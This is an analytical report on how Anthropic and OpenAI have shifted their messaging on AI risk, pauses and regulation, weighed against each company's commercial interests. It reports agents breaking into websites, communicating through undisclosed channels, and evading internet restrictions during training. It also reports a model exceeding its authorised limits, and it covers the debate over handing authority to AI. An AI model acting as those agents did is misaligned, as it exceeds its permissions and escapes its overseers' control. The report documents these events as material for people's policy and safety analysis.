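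The argument is reasonable, and it resembles the game theory that Forlini applied to Meta. But a pledge to pause is useful mainly because it holds when pausing is inconvenient. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, the new condition will seldom apply for long. Outsiders also have little power over the policy. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document to satisfy that law.

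### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced the most concrete steps Anthropic has taken so far. Some accounts run together what the company did and what Amodei wants the law to require. Giving the government power to block releases and training is a proposal for legislation, and Anthropic has not placed itself under any such power. What it has done, or says it is doing, is the following:

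- It moved pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.
- It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* describes this as an experiment; Amodei says the wait may grow.
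- It paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported, and limited its own staff's use of one model while testing continued.
- It moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the first group came mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and that the second includes senior technical leaders.
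- It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal.

Amodei said no incident had prompted these measures. That counts against the view of the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who told Scientific American in June that Anthropic's talk of a pause was not "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to go "full speed ahead". Putting off its next model and moving the people who build its models to other work are inconsistent with that description. The limit on internal use also goes further than Meta's delay of Muse, which applied only to the launch.

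Still, the steps are small compared with the warnings. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff that autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If that held for all of Anthropic's progress, a year's work would now yield what two years' work used to, or nearly 1.8 years' worth with six weeks taken out. Smaller research projects are also continuing during the delay. Investors did not seem troubled, since Anthropic's newly listed shares rose 15.9% that day.

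The 14-day wait addresses the danger Amodei emphasises most, AI building its successors with too little human understanding. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports his view that even a short delay prevents a new model from starting on the next generation at once. That is true, but two weeks is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants the law to require. Anthropic's own development also increasingly depends on the process it is warning about. It told investors in its share prospectus that each new Claude "directly accelerates development of the next", and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September.

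Anthropic alone decides whether it is satisfied in January. Embedded evaluators could make that decision easier to check, but thezvi reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access that "employee-like" implies, partly to protect trade secrets. Even so, METR's visit was useful, because without it outsiders would have had only Anthropic's word for how fast it is moving.

### The reported wish to hand over authority

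Five days before the announcement, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a dispute over whether people should willingly step aside for AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, which summarises the Axios report, cites anonymous sources who said that some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei agree that humans will and should safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, and should not fight to keep it. A spokesperson disputed this, saying that Amodei has consistently supported human oversight and that Anthropic trains Claude to preserve human control.

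Amodei replied the next day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of his post. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always claimed it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he argued, people should not give up self-government for efficiency, and the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He thought his critics were confusing government by AI with the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

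That distinction explains some of his earlier remarks better than others. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes him as saying in February 2026, about "life-critical, safety-critical cases", that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. This could easily refer to particular tasks. His late 2024 prediction that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order humans around goes well beyond tasks, though predicting this does not mean he wanted it. His published essays support the denial. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he warned against AI companies seizing power, including in order to give it to an AI.

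The denial covers Amodei's own views, so it does not show what his employees think. The report relies on sources nobody else can question, and rivals had reasons to repeat it. If some staff hold the view attributed to them, that matters for Anthropic's warnings, because people who expect a safe handover may work less hard to keep the ability to reverse it. Amodei said in the same week that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. He did not say how much autonomy would be too much.

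### The case for building what one fears

Anthropic defends its strategy by first claiming that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it. It then argues that the most important safety research needs the most capable models. In 2023 it wrote that the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that proving a future model dangerous will require having that model. Renting access to a rival's model would not be enough, because researchers have to look inside a model and retrain it.

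The other half of the defence is influence on other companies, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He says he asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can create the same pressure. He concludes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it.

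There is evidence for this influence. Other developers published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. But a company that believes its good practices spread should expect its retreats to spread too. Two months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Meta changed its wording from stopping development to "Develop with Mitigations", though nothing shows that one change led to the other. The recruiting mechanism also works best for practices that job candidates can see and name, which excludes much of what happens during training.

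The research argument justifies working near the frontier but does not require a company to lead it. Anthropic once seemed to accept this. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing a version only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By September 2026, Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* described progress at the frontier as dominated by Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei admits a "real tension", since being the leading company gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field. He also concedes that the Race to the Top works to some extent even for a company that is behind. Thezvi takes this as a reason for Anthropic to settle for second place, because racing for the lead induces others to race too.

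Amodei also says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That is a reason not to stop the whole American industry while China continues, but a much weaker reason for one company not to stop, because OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of China. Anthropic would answer that those companies are less careful, which returns to its claim about influence.

Anthropic's incentives are a further difficulty. In his notes on *Core Views*, the software researcher Andy Matuschak objected that Anthropic had said nothing about the pressure on its founders, funders and employees to go faster, and that a company claiming it could resist such pressure owed readers a detailed explanation. The objection is stronger now that Anthropic has public shareholders. According to a former employee cited in The Week's *Anthropic: The ‘responsible’ AI company?*, many staff think it "responsible" for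 the firm "to acquire more power" because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. That reasoning can be used to defend almost any expansion on safety grounds.

It is also hard to say what would count against the strategy. Anthropic can credit its example if rivals become more careful, or say that a careful company is needed more than ever if they become more reckless. Amodei's one condition for stopping does not cover every way the strategy could fail. Even if safe AI is possible, Anthropic's presence might do more to speed up the race than to improve safety. The company does not appear to have said how it would detect that or how it would respond.

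## How has OpenAI's message on risk changed?

OpenAI's leaders warned of catastrophe before Anthropic existed and have never withdrawn the warning, though they have stressed it more in some years than in others. The company's position on regulation has changed much more. Sam Altman, its chief executive, asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023 but agreed in 2025 that prior government approval of AI models would be "disastrous". In 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements.

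### 2015 to 2023: early warnings and Superalignment

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more likely to happen but less likely to kill everyone. In a second post he asked governments to regulate the technology. His private messages that spring were similar. In an email to Elon Musk, which came out years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman wrote that humanity could almost certainly not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Altman both feared the technology and wanted to compete to build it before OpenAI existed, so neither motive replaced the other at some later date.

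OpenAI began as a non-profit. In its 2018 charter, it expressed concern about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It promised to stop competing with any careful project that shared its values and came close to AGI first, and to help that project instead. In 2019 it held back the full version of its GPT-2 text model for nine months because it feared misuse.

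OpenAI's warnings grew more prominent after it released ChatGPT in November 2022, even though it then had much more to lose from frightening people. In February 2023 Altman wrote that the company would "operate as if these risks are existential". In May he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Two weeks later he, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

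In 2022, OpenAI urged European officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves, according to documents obtained by Time magazine. This is compatible with Altman's call for licences, because GPT-3 posed no risk of extinction and he wanted licences for much stronger systems. But OpenAI has often asked for strict rules on future models while resisting rules on the ones it sells. Critics also suspected that a licensing agency would protect OpenAI from newcomers, although Altman told senators that the agency should leave small companies and open-source projects alone.

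OpenAI described the difficulty of alignment most clearly in July 2023, when it announced Superalignment, a team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The company wrote that it had no solution for steering or controlling a superintelligent AI, because its existing methods relied on human feedback and people could not reliably judge the work of systems much smarter than themselves. It gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems and 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023.

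The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it at great scale. The team would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, search the resulting models for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. The team's best-known experiment, published that December, tested whether a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The researchers trained GPT-4 on labels produced by a model of about GPT-2's ability, as a stand-in for people supervising something smarter. GPT-4 did better than its supervisor, and with an extra technique it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. The method worked less well at predicting which chat answers people prefer. GPT-4 had also learned from a great deal of human writing about such tasks, which would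 not exist for tasks beyond human ability.

Setting a four-year deadline only makes sense for a problem that is hard but solvable, which corresponds to the middle of Anthropic's three scenarios.

### 2024 and 2025: competition comes first

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss Altman in November 2023 but then changed his mind, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike, who soon joined Anthropic, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the 20% it had been promised. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other teams. In October it also disbanded the group that studied how ready the company and the world were for AGI.

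OpenAI's tone probably changed partly because it lost people whose job was to say that alignment was unsolved. But Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time, so the departures were also a result of a change already under way. New technical evidence is a weaker explanation. OpenAI's reasoning models, released that autumn, gave researchers written reasoning to check for signs of trouble, but nothing the company published in 2024 showed that alignment, which it had given itself four years to solve, had become easy.

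The timing of the change fits competition and politics better. In July 2024 Altman argued in the Washington Post that the world had to choose whether AI would be led by the United States and its allies or by authoritarian governments. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model close to OpenAI's best public one. The same day, Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that American companies needed relief from state AI laws and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead.

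A month later the company revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" levels. Under the new version, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

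These are real conditions, though OpenAI would decide whether it had met them. Defenders of the clause can argue that if a dangerous capability is already freely available, withholding it from OpenAI's customers protects nobody. That argument works for a specific skill that an attacker could get elsewhere, but it is much weaker for loss of control, because a second uncontrolled system adds to the danger of the first. Anthropic's October 2024 policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards in similar circumstances. OpenAI does not appear to have invoked its clause.

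At a hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked Altman how harmful a heavy-handed European-style system of prior approval would be. Altman said it would be "disastrous". In 2023 he had proposed licences, but only above a threshold, so this was a large change though not quite a reversal. Both times he roughly agreed with the chairman, since Richard Blumenthal, who ran the 2023 hearing, wanted regulation. The transcripts don't show whether Altman had changed his mind or adapted to a new government.

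Altman still expressed concern in public. In a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the takeoff towards superintelligence had started and that alignment should be solved before superintelligence is made widely available. The essay was generally cheerful, though, and the point about alignment took up only a few lines.

### November 2025 to July 2026: two messages at once

On 6 November 2025 OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations*, which called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic". Mint's *OpenAI warns of catastrophic risk amid exponential AI development* described it as one of the company's most striking public warnings. OpenAI said that AI was already "80% of the way to an AI researcher" and expected it to make very small discoveries in 2026. Das (2025), in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*, reports that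 OpenAI wanted alignment research to inform a global decision on whether to slow development before systems could improve themselves. OpenAI also recommended that the leading developers share safety research and agree on ways to reduce racing.

OpenAI pointed to faster progress as the reason for its concern, and models had improved quickly that year. The company also had a corporate reason to talk about safety. Nine days before the warning, it had completed a restructuring that gave its business a more conventional corporate form, after negotiating safety commitments with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both reasons may have played a part. The warning also put little burden on OpenAI, because it concerned systems that did not exist yet, and the same document opposed a patchwork of state rules for existing systems.

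In February 2026 Altman told a summit in India that the world needed "something like the IAEA", the United Nations agency that inspects nuclear sites. Hours later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, explained the idea in a Hindustan Times interview, *We endorse the need for global AI regulation*, as a "nascent" network of national AI safety institutes that would gradually agree on standards. This was much weaker than Altman's comparison suggested, because the institutes give advice, whereas the IAEA has binding standards and inspectors with treaty powers. Lehane also criticised a "dark, doomer" philosophy that he said would concentrate the technology in a few hands.

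Lehane returned to this theme in April. In TechRadar's *OpenAI policy exec touts the benefits of AI*, he complained that "Doomers" had a very dark view of humanity and that people in the industry had predicted extreme things that "haven't come to fruition". He was speaking mainly about jobs, energy bills and children, so he did not directly contradict OpenAI's warning about superintelligence. But anyone who heard only Lehane would not have guessed that OpenAI had called the risks potentially catastrophic five months earlier. TechRadar also cited a Pew poll in which only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, which gave OpenAI a good reason to sound hopeful. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was funding a political group that campaigns against state-by-state AI regulation.

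That summer OpenAI backed both the public letter supporting open weights and the letter asking Washington to help build tools for pacing AI. These positions can be consistent, because a government could slow the few most powerful training projects and still let everyone share weaker models. They become harder to defend together as open models such as Kimi K3 catch up with the most powerful ones.

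### August and September 2026: incidents, pauses and mandatory rules

The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents led the company to change its behaviour as well as its language. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The company said it also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model to date, and Brockman called the release the beginning of the AGI era.

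On 9 September Lehane published OpenAI's call for binding federal rules. "The prospect of AI-accelerated AI development demands more than voluntary commitments," he wrote, as quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI wanted common tests, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) reports that the company also wanted agreement on the conditions that would justify slowing or halting development, and did not endorse any particular federal bill.

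*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates", or tests that a model must pass before release, among the company's requests. This is the most surprising request, given Altman's testimony the year before. Depending on who decides whether a model has passed, the gates could be anything from a company checklist to the prior approval Altman had called disastrous.

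OpenAI explained the change as a response to "the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". That is plausible, but several other pressures were at work in the same week:

- Reuters had just reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than 10 previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned communication. Company officials had also known for weeks, without saying so, that agents had hijacked a German website.
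- Members of Congress were increasingly talking about drawing up rules of their own.
- OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors tend to prefer one predictable national law.

NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that critics close to the White House suspected the big companies of wanting rules to protect their dominance. OpenAI's request doesn't fit that suspicion very well, because it asked Congress to regulate only the handful of companies building the most powerful models and to leave open models alone. Such rules would burden OpenAI but spare its smaller competitors.

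This time, OpenAI's lobbying changed along with its message. It endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously lobbied against, though the governor signed two of them that same day. It also said it would keep supporting state laws until Congress acted, after years of wanting the federal government to act instead of the states.

A few days after Amodei called for AI companies to pace frontier AI development, Altman agreed and matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. In a post on 14 September, he said AI could go very badly if people lost control of the future to it or if power became concentrated in a single person or company, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). He also told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing development of its leading models, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente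 que os humanos* (2026).

The promise was tested on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got round OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Within days the company said it was pausing training, evaluation and other uses of its most capable models wherever they could operate external tools. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* mentions a leak of users' images and unauthorised access to government websites among the failures that led up to the pause. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

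These decisions are the best evidence that OpenAI's concern goes beyond words, because they delayed products while it was racing competitors. Most of them were reactions, though, and any company whose software keeps breaking into other people's systems has to stop and fix it, if only to avoid lawsuits, whatever it believes about extinction. The GPT-6.1 case is stronger evidence, because OpenAI's own tests found the problem before the public had the model. It is also unclear how long the September pause lasted. OpenAI has since written about it in the past tense, while Webtekno reported that it was uncertain whether the pause had ended.

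Despite its new caution, OpenAI did not support every proposal for slowing the industry. In a memo covered in *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026), Lehane wrote that a moratorium on building data centres "could well be the 2028 version" of the 2002 vote for war in Iraq. Opponents of data centres are often concerned about electricity bills or local land use, and a moratorium would be a crude safety measure, but it would limit the computing power available to AI companies, including OpenAI.

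### Altman against a "handover"

In November OpenAI's leaders began to emphasise a danger that would remain even if alignment succeeded. In a New York Times interview on 18 November, Altman said that control could pass to AI accidentally or deliberately, and that he and Brockman both thought giving control away would be a "terrible idea". EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman differ on the risks and safeguards.

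The same day, OpenAI published *The Silent Consensus*, an essay by Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, that explains how a gradual handover could happen. Ball asks the reader to imagine a company whose AI systems do nearly everything better than people, from research to negotiating contracts. Human managers only slow the company down, so its owners have a powerful incentive to let the AI systems run it. If the whole economy goes the same way, people give up their leading role in commerce, and perhaps later in politics, without any machine rebelling. The "silent consensus" is the industry's widespread but rarely stated expectation that something like this will happen. Ball wrote that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

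His mechanism depends on competition. A company that kept people in charge out of principle would lose business to one that didn't, so promises by individual companies would not be enough. Common rules, such as required human approval for certain decisions, could remove that disadvantage as long as countries did not compete by relaxing them.

Mills reported that some Anthropic employees favoured a handover, and quoted Altman and Ball among those opposed. She also described a slide, disclosed in litigation, that gave Anthropic's "vision for a better world" as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", though a single slide from several years ago is weak evidence of the company's present plans. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi thinks that the criticism Mills attributed to "top AI executives" came largely from OpenAI. If so, the rivalry Mills was reporting on partly shaped her story.

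Amodei made a similar complaint in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint from Axios, accusing rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He has a point, since OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents that take over more and more work. The two chief executives agree on the principle almost word for word. Amodei's post, as reproduced by NDTV Profit, also calls turning over governance to AI a "terrible idea". The companies have not settled how much work machines should do unsupervised, which Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) treats as a separate question.

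People inside OpenAI have doubts about how to keep the promise. Boaz Barak, a researcher there, thinks that aligned AI systems could help people monitor and contain misaligned ones, but that on the current path people would quickly lose control. According to thezvi, Barak's approach would work only if something limited how fast AI advances, and Barak has no good way to choose or enforce that limit.

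### The essay of 30 November

Altman and Brockman proposed a kind of cap five days after Amodei's reply, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that developers should accept evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. They also warn that people might not be able to control even perfectly aligned AI, which continues the argument about handover.

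They suggest measuring capability with perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. For a passage of *N* words, where the model gives each actual next word a probability *p*, it is exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*). A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely words.

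Perplexity changes smoothly and doesn't depend on a particular exam, but it has serious limits. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who presented the idea on 22 November, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much better at solving problems with little change in its perplexity. OpenAI promised to publish its figures, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Perplexity also gives no obvious place to draw a line relative to people, because large models already predict text better than most people do.

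The requirement for passing the first threshold is more promising. Altman and Brockman want it to depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can still tell what a model is doing and why. They say models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. This claim deserves more weight than a boast because it goes against OpenAI's interest, since the company sells those models and relies on monitoring to keep them safe.

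Amodei had published his second essay on pacing a few hours earlier. He welcomed the perplexity measure as a step towards a common standard, but the proposals differ on most practical points. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles.

| | Altman and Brockman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | Developers, through shared standards | Congress, with states free to be stricter in many areas |
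| When the rules apply | At successive capability thresholds | When training starts, when staff begin using a model, and at release |
| Who checks | Not stated | Government agencies or licensed third parties, with embedded evaluators |
| Penalty for falling short | Not stated | Authorities can block training, internal use or release |
| Ceiling on intelligence relative to people | Yes, rising over time | None proposed |
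| Wait before a model helps build its successor | None proposed | 60 to 90 days, which the regulator could extend |

Altman and Brockman do not mention government, so it is unclear how the shared standards fit with OpenAI's September request for mandatory federal rules, or whether a company that broke the standards would face any consequence. Their silence does not mean that OpenAI has abandoned the request.

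OpenAI now goes further than Anthropic on one point, because Altman and Brockman think that a gap in intelligence could be dangerous in itself. Amodei mainly fears AI that people build carelessly or misuse, and he proposes no upper limit on what careful developers may build. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that his position did not come naturally to him: "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more." Commercial interest could also explain OpenAI's position. An upper limit would bind the leading developer first, and many in the industry thought in November that Anthropic was closest to superintelligence.

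The essay ends with a promise to forgo superintelligence if building it would make people lose control of their future. Like Amodei's promise to stop if he ever concluded that AI could not be built safely, this one has no stated test for when it would apply. Altman and Brockman also complained that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost". They did not say what OpenAI would do if a less careful rival went ahead, which is the situation OpenAI wrote its 2025 clause to address.

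## Do the companies' positions follow their commercial interests?

The companies' positions partly follow their commercial interests. A company's business is a good guide to which rules it will support, but a much poorer one to how dangerous it says AI is. Anthropic and OpenAI make money in similar ways, yet they gave the White House very different advice in early 2025. Meta kept arguing for open models after closing its own best ones.

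### What the rules would cost each company

Meta makes most of its money from advertising. Its AI tools keep people on its apps and help advertisers reach them, so it can afford to give models away. Zuckerberg wrote in his July 2024 letter on open models that Meta, unlike its closed rivals, did not depend on selling access to its models. Releasing Llama therefore cost Meta little, and it put pressure on the prices of companies that relied on those sales.

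Anthropic told investors that "substantially all of our revenue" comes from AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so it has no other business to fall back on. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei said that most of the revenue came from other companies that use Claude inside their own products. About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Many of these customers can cut their spending at any time, but Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $269 billion for computing power, and it owes most of that however little it uses.

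OpenAI also sells access to its models, but it has put off listing its shares until 2027, so it has published no comparable accounts. Nvidia supplies the industry's chips, so it earns more when more people train and run models, whoever they are.

The table sets out roughly what three kinds of rule would mean for each business.

| Company | Strict testing before release | Limits on open weights | Coordinated slowdown |
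|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Delays products, though Meta can easily pay for the tests | Cost it little now that its best models are closed, but take away a means of undercutting rivals | Helps it catch up if only the leaders have to slow down; otherwise stops it overtaking them |
| Anthropic | Delays the new models that bring in most of its revenue, but weighs more heavily on smaller rivals | Weaken its cheapest competitors | Lets each model earn for longer if rivals slow down too; loses it customers if they don't |
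| OpenAI | Much the same as for Anthropic | Weaken its cheapest competitors, but restrict the open models it releases itself | Much the same as for Anthropic |
| Nvidia | Little direct cost | Leave fewer customers who buy chips to run models themselves | Reduces demand for chips |

The commercial effect of a slowdown depends most on whether every developer takes part. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. If Anthropic alone stopped releasing models, its customers could soon find better ones elsewhere. Customers would have nothing newer to buy if every developer stopped, and Anthropic could earn money from each model for longer while spending less on training the next. A company thinking only of profit would therefore refuse to slow down alone but might welcome a joint slowdown. Anthropic takes the same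 position, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also found in the company's prospectus.

A slowdown confined to American companies would be less attractive to Anthropic. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI cited in Yeni Şafak, so a long American pause could wipe out the lead that Anthropic charges for. Amodei has also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, Axios reported in July. Those controls would slow Chinese rivals too. Together, the slowdown and the controls suit Anthropic commercially, but someone who sincerely feared that an authoritarian state would build powerful AI first would ask for the same things.

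### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026, and this liability makes it the best source on how the company earns money and what delays would cost.

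Anthropic's IPO filing is less useful as a test of whether the company believes its own warnings, because securities law gives companies a reason to list every danger they can think of. Shareholders can't easily claim that a company hid a risk it had disclosed. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Even so, Anthropic went further than most. Risk factors fill 93 of its filing's 335 pages, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX, which owns xAI.

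Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, a Reuters report on an earlier draft, Wang and Soni (2026) wrote that few companies, if any, had ever warned investors of possible human extinction. Thezvi thought the final version was too mild because it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment as a routine problem and played down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Both descriptions can be right, since the document is alarming for a prospectus but mild compared with Amodei's September essay. Anthropic seems to have chosen the milder language for prospective shareholders.

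The passages about money are harder to dismiss as lawyers' caution. Anthropic said that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained competitors. It also said that new models drive its revenue, and that staying at the frontier inherently involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. It said the returns on its safety spending were unclear. Safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety.

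Anthropic would also lose revenue by enforcing its rules faster. It estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, and it keeps earning from such customers while it investigates. Its revenue over those months was about $33 billion, so the share is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of those customers had broken only commercial terms, so this isn't a measure of dangerous use.

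Other parts of the prospectus show that caution can also serve Anthropic's financial interests. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the warning that Anthropic may have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense" if it discovers a dangerous capability after release. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic also warned that a serious incident involving any company's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business. Anthropic therefore has a selfish reason to want its rivals to be careful that is unrelated to driving them out of the market.

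Anthropic's listing raised a record $81 billion, so the warnings evidently did not put investors off, and some people suspect they helped. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the industry's warnings might be "PR and marketing" ahead of share sales. A warning that a product is extraordinarily powerful can make it more appealing. But according to the same article, AI shares fell sharply after Amodei's September call for a slowdown, which makes that call look less like marketing.

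Dagens PS also reports how Anthropic reconciled that call with releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. The company said it was concerned about future models that could fully automate AI research, which leaves its current products unaffected. OpenAI has often made the same distinction.

Amodei's proposed legal limit on recursive self-improvement fits less well with the theory that he is only protecting his business. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company told investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would also bind rivals, but it would set back the leading company most, and many in the industry think that is Anthropic.

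### The case that safety rules protect the leaders

In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, but he left most of the economics unstated. The economic argument for his charge starts with fixed costs, because audits, evaluators and secure facilities cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. A hypothetical compliance cost of $50 million a year would be less than 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but half the annual revenue of a start-up earning $100 million.

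Safety rules can also require things that open-weight developers cannot do. A law requiring developers to be able to recall a model or monitor its use would in effect ban open weights. That would remove closed developers' cheapest competitors just as they were catching up. Yeni Şafak reports that the Chinese company Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the cost of Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there, which it could lose to open models.

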